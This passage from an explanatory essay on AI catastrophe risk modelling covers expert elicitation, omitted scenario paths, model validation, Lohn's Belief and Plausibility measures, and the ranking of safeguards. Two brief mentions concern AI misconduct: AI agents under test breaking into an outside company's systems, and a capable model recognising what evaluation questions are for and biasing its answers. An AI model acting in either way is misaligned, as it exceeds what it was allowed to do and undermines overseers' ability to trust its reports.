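SaferAI's researchers nevertheless defend detailed questions. Experts in their workshops said that narrow questions were easier to reason about, and the researchers found it easier to get experts to agree on them. If an analyst asks only for the total yearly risk, each expert may have a different kind of attack in mind, and nobody will notice. The researchers concede that multiplying the answers may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. They would like to ask for the total as well, to check the detailed model, but they have lacked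 the money and the experts' time.

It is worth comparing the detailed questions with the direct one before anyone adds more detail. An analyst could give half a panel the detailed questions and the other half the direct one, and have both estimate a loss that will soon be known. Until then, the better reason to split the question is to see where the experts think the risk comes from, since no one has shown that splitting it also makes the total more accurate.

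### What the graphs leave out

A causal graph can give a good estimate of total risk only if it includes most of the ways harm could happen. In their September 2026 paper on the workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear power, where engineers can list most of the ways a plant could fail. AI systems have so many uses that modellers have to pick a few scenarios, and nobody has an objective test for whether they have picked enough. Touzet and colleagues add that published scenarios tend to stay within one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually omit part of the chain from hazard to harm.

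In July 2026, AI agents that were being tested broke into an outside company's systems. SaferAI's published graphs, which start with people who use AI to attack, seem to have had no path for this event.

The workshop's participants suggested that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk because they omit some scenarios. That would follow if omission were the only error, but a model can also overstate the risk from the scenarios it includes, and then its total could be too high or too low. An analyst can at least ask the panel what share of the damage would come from routes outside the graph. An expert who answers 60% is implying that the true total is two and a half times what the graph shows.

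Most models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If a new AI system raises only one of them to 60%, the attack's chance of success goes from 6.3% to 7.5%. If it raises all four, the attack's chance roughly doubles to 13%. Modellers could represent these links, but experts would have to estimate how closely each pair of inputs moves together, and there are 10 pairs with five inputs and 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that poor estimates of the links could add more uncertainty than they remove, which is a good reason to keep a model small.

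Most of the models also describe a single moment, but defenders and attackers respond to each other over time. During an attack that lasts for weeks, the defenders may close one way in and the attackers may find another. Over a year, the first successful attacks may prompt other firms to patch their systems. If the chance of success is 8% until July and 4% afterwards, a model that uses 8% all year overstates the damage by a third. The modeller could add dated variables or simulate how the two sides respond to each other, but either approach needs more inputs. The workshop's participants preferred to update a model whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates. They doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

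### Checking a model before the disaster

Models of AI catastrophes can't be checked against records of past events, as insurers can check flood models, because no such records exist. Jackson and colleagues point out that the models are also meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Even for cyberattacks, sources disagree about the damage and seldom record whether AI was involved. Comparing attacks made with and without AI will also get harder, because before long few attackers will work without it.

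The paper proposes partial tests instead. A modeller can vary each input and see how much the result changes, or check whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. These tests check robustness and coherence, but a model with a missing path could still pass them all.

Experiments can test single steps in a model. Suppose a model assumes that an AI system raises a novice's chance of breaking into a test network from 20% to 40%. A trial with 100 novices using the AI system and 100 without it would very probably detect an effect of that size. Estimating how many novices would try to break into a real company's network would require other evidence. Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording every assumption and the evidence for it, so that modellers can see which assumptions a new incident contradicts.

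Estimates are harder to check when the expert is a language model, because it is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable model might also recognise what the questions are for and bias its answers.

Workshop participants nearly agreed that the field should have several models rather than a single best one. If models with different assumptions give similar results, those results deserve more confidence, and if the results differ, the modellers can find out which assumption is responsible. Weather forecasters also average several models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. They can set these weights because they soon learn what the weather was, whereas the weights for models of AI catastrophe would have to come from judgment. Agreement between the models would also add little confidence if the modellers had all used the same benchmarks, consulted the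 same experts and omitted the same paths.

Participants doubted that complicated models are worth building with such poor data. They suggested combining many weak sources of evidence to get at least the right order of magnitude. This aim is realistic when deciding which risks deserve attention, but not when choosing between most safeguards.

### Describing ignorance without a probability

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who also worked on the workshop paper, argues that a probability is often the wrong thing to ask for. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, she would put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But she has definite evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, and evidence against it on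 two.

Lohn calls the strength of the evidence for an outcome its Belief, here 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome, here 4/6. The difference between them is ignorance. An expert can express these with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N).

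Experts who give the same probability can differ greatly in their ignorance. One who says 25% may have C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, which leaves no ignorance, while another may have C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, which leaves almost total ignorance. Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned participants, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could in principle have the same Belief, 0.05%, and disagree only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is. Lohn does not claim that they do, and their stated reasons suggest otherwise, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

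The numbers become harder to interpret when an analyst combines experts' estimates. Suppose one expert assigns a belief of 0.15 to catastrophe, another assigns 0.2, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. Multiplying their beliefs gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

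| What the experts think about the rest | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are certain of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| They are certain of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| They don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |

Dempster's rule gives a lower estimate than either expert gave. That is reasonable if each expert has separate evidence against a catastrophe, but people who study AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so the rule would count those arguments twice. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends a version of the geometric pool, which gives a result between the two experts' estimates.

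Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange and varied results, and that experts have had less practice with Belief than with probability. Belief and Plausibility also may not settle a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent a $1 billion disaster with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Multiplying the loss by each figure gives $30 million and $320 million, so the official could justify either buying the safeguard or going without it. Lohn also warns that the two figures are not always lower and upper bounds on the probability. A single probability does give an answer, but that answer may depend more on the expert's guess about what she doesn't know than on evidence.

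Probabilities are still the better choice where there are many past cases, and Lohn agrees that there often are for cyberattacks. For unprecedented catastrophes, his simplest proposal is worth adopting with or without the mathematics. After asking for a probability, the analyst should ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An official could then see whether a 25% estimate rests on a lot of evidence or hardly any.

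### Setting thresholds and ranking safeguards

A regulator who sets a risk threshold needs to know how large the risk is. Suppose the threshold is a 6% chance per year of a billion-dollar attack, and a model estimates 7.5% but could be wrong by a factor of three. The true figure could be anywhere from 2.5% to 22.5%, so the risk could be above or below the threshold. If the model gives a lower bound, a result above the threshold shows that the risk is too high, but a result below it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

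Ranking safeguards can require less accuracy than estimating the yearly damage, as Jackson and colleagues argue. Two models might give very different estimates of the damage and still rank two safeguards in the same order. For example, suppose the damage is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the loss per attack. A safeguard that halves the chance of success then prevents more damage than one that cuts the number of attempts by a fifth. This holds whether the yearly total is $14 million or $1.4 billion, because an error in the total changes the estimates for both safeguards by the same factor.

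The ranking of the safeguards can change when their costs differ. Suppose the first costs $40 million a year and the second $5 million. If yearly damage is $144 million, the first is the better buy, with a net benefit of $32 million compared with $24 million for the second. At $50 million, the first loses $15 million and the second gains $5 million. At $14 million, neither is worth buying. The order reverses at about $117 million, so an official who has to pay for the safeguards needs to know the size of the risk, at least well enough to tell whether yearly damage is above or below that figure.

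A path missing from the graph can reverse a ranking of safeguards, even one that ignores costs. If four-fifths of the attacks that the first safeguard blocks succeed anyway by a route outside the graph, that safeguard prevents only 10% of the damage, half as much as the second. Several models that all omit the route would produce the same wrong order. Experts who give the same forecast for opposite reasons will also rank safeguards differently, as with access controls and faster patching. When comparing different kinds of harm, such as email fraud and espionage, analysts cannot assume that errors will cancel, because each total has its own errors.

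Before relying on a ranking of safeguards, the analyst should ask the experts how attackers would respond to each one, and recalculate the ranking with those responses included. She should also calculate how large the risk would have to be for the ranking to change once costs are counted. If all plausible estimates of the risk are above that figure, or all are below it, the official can choose between the safeguards without an accurate estimate.
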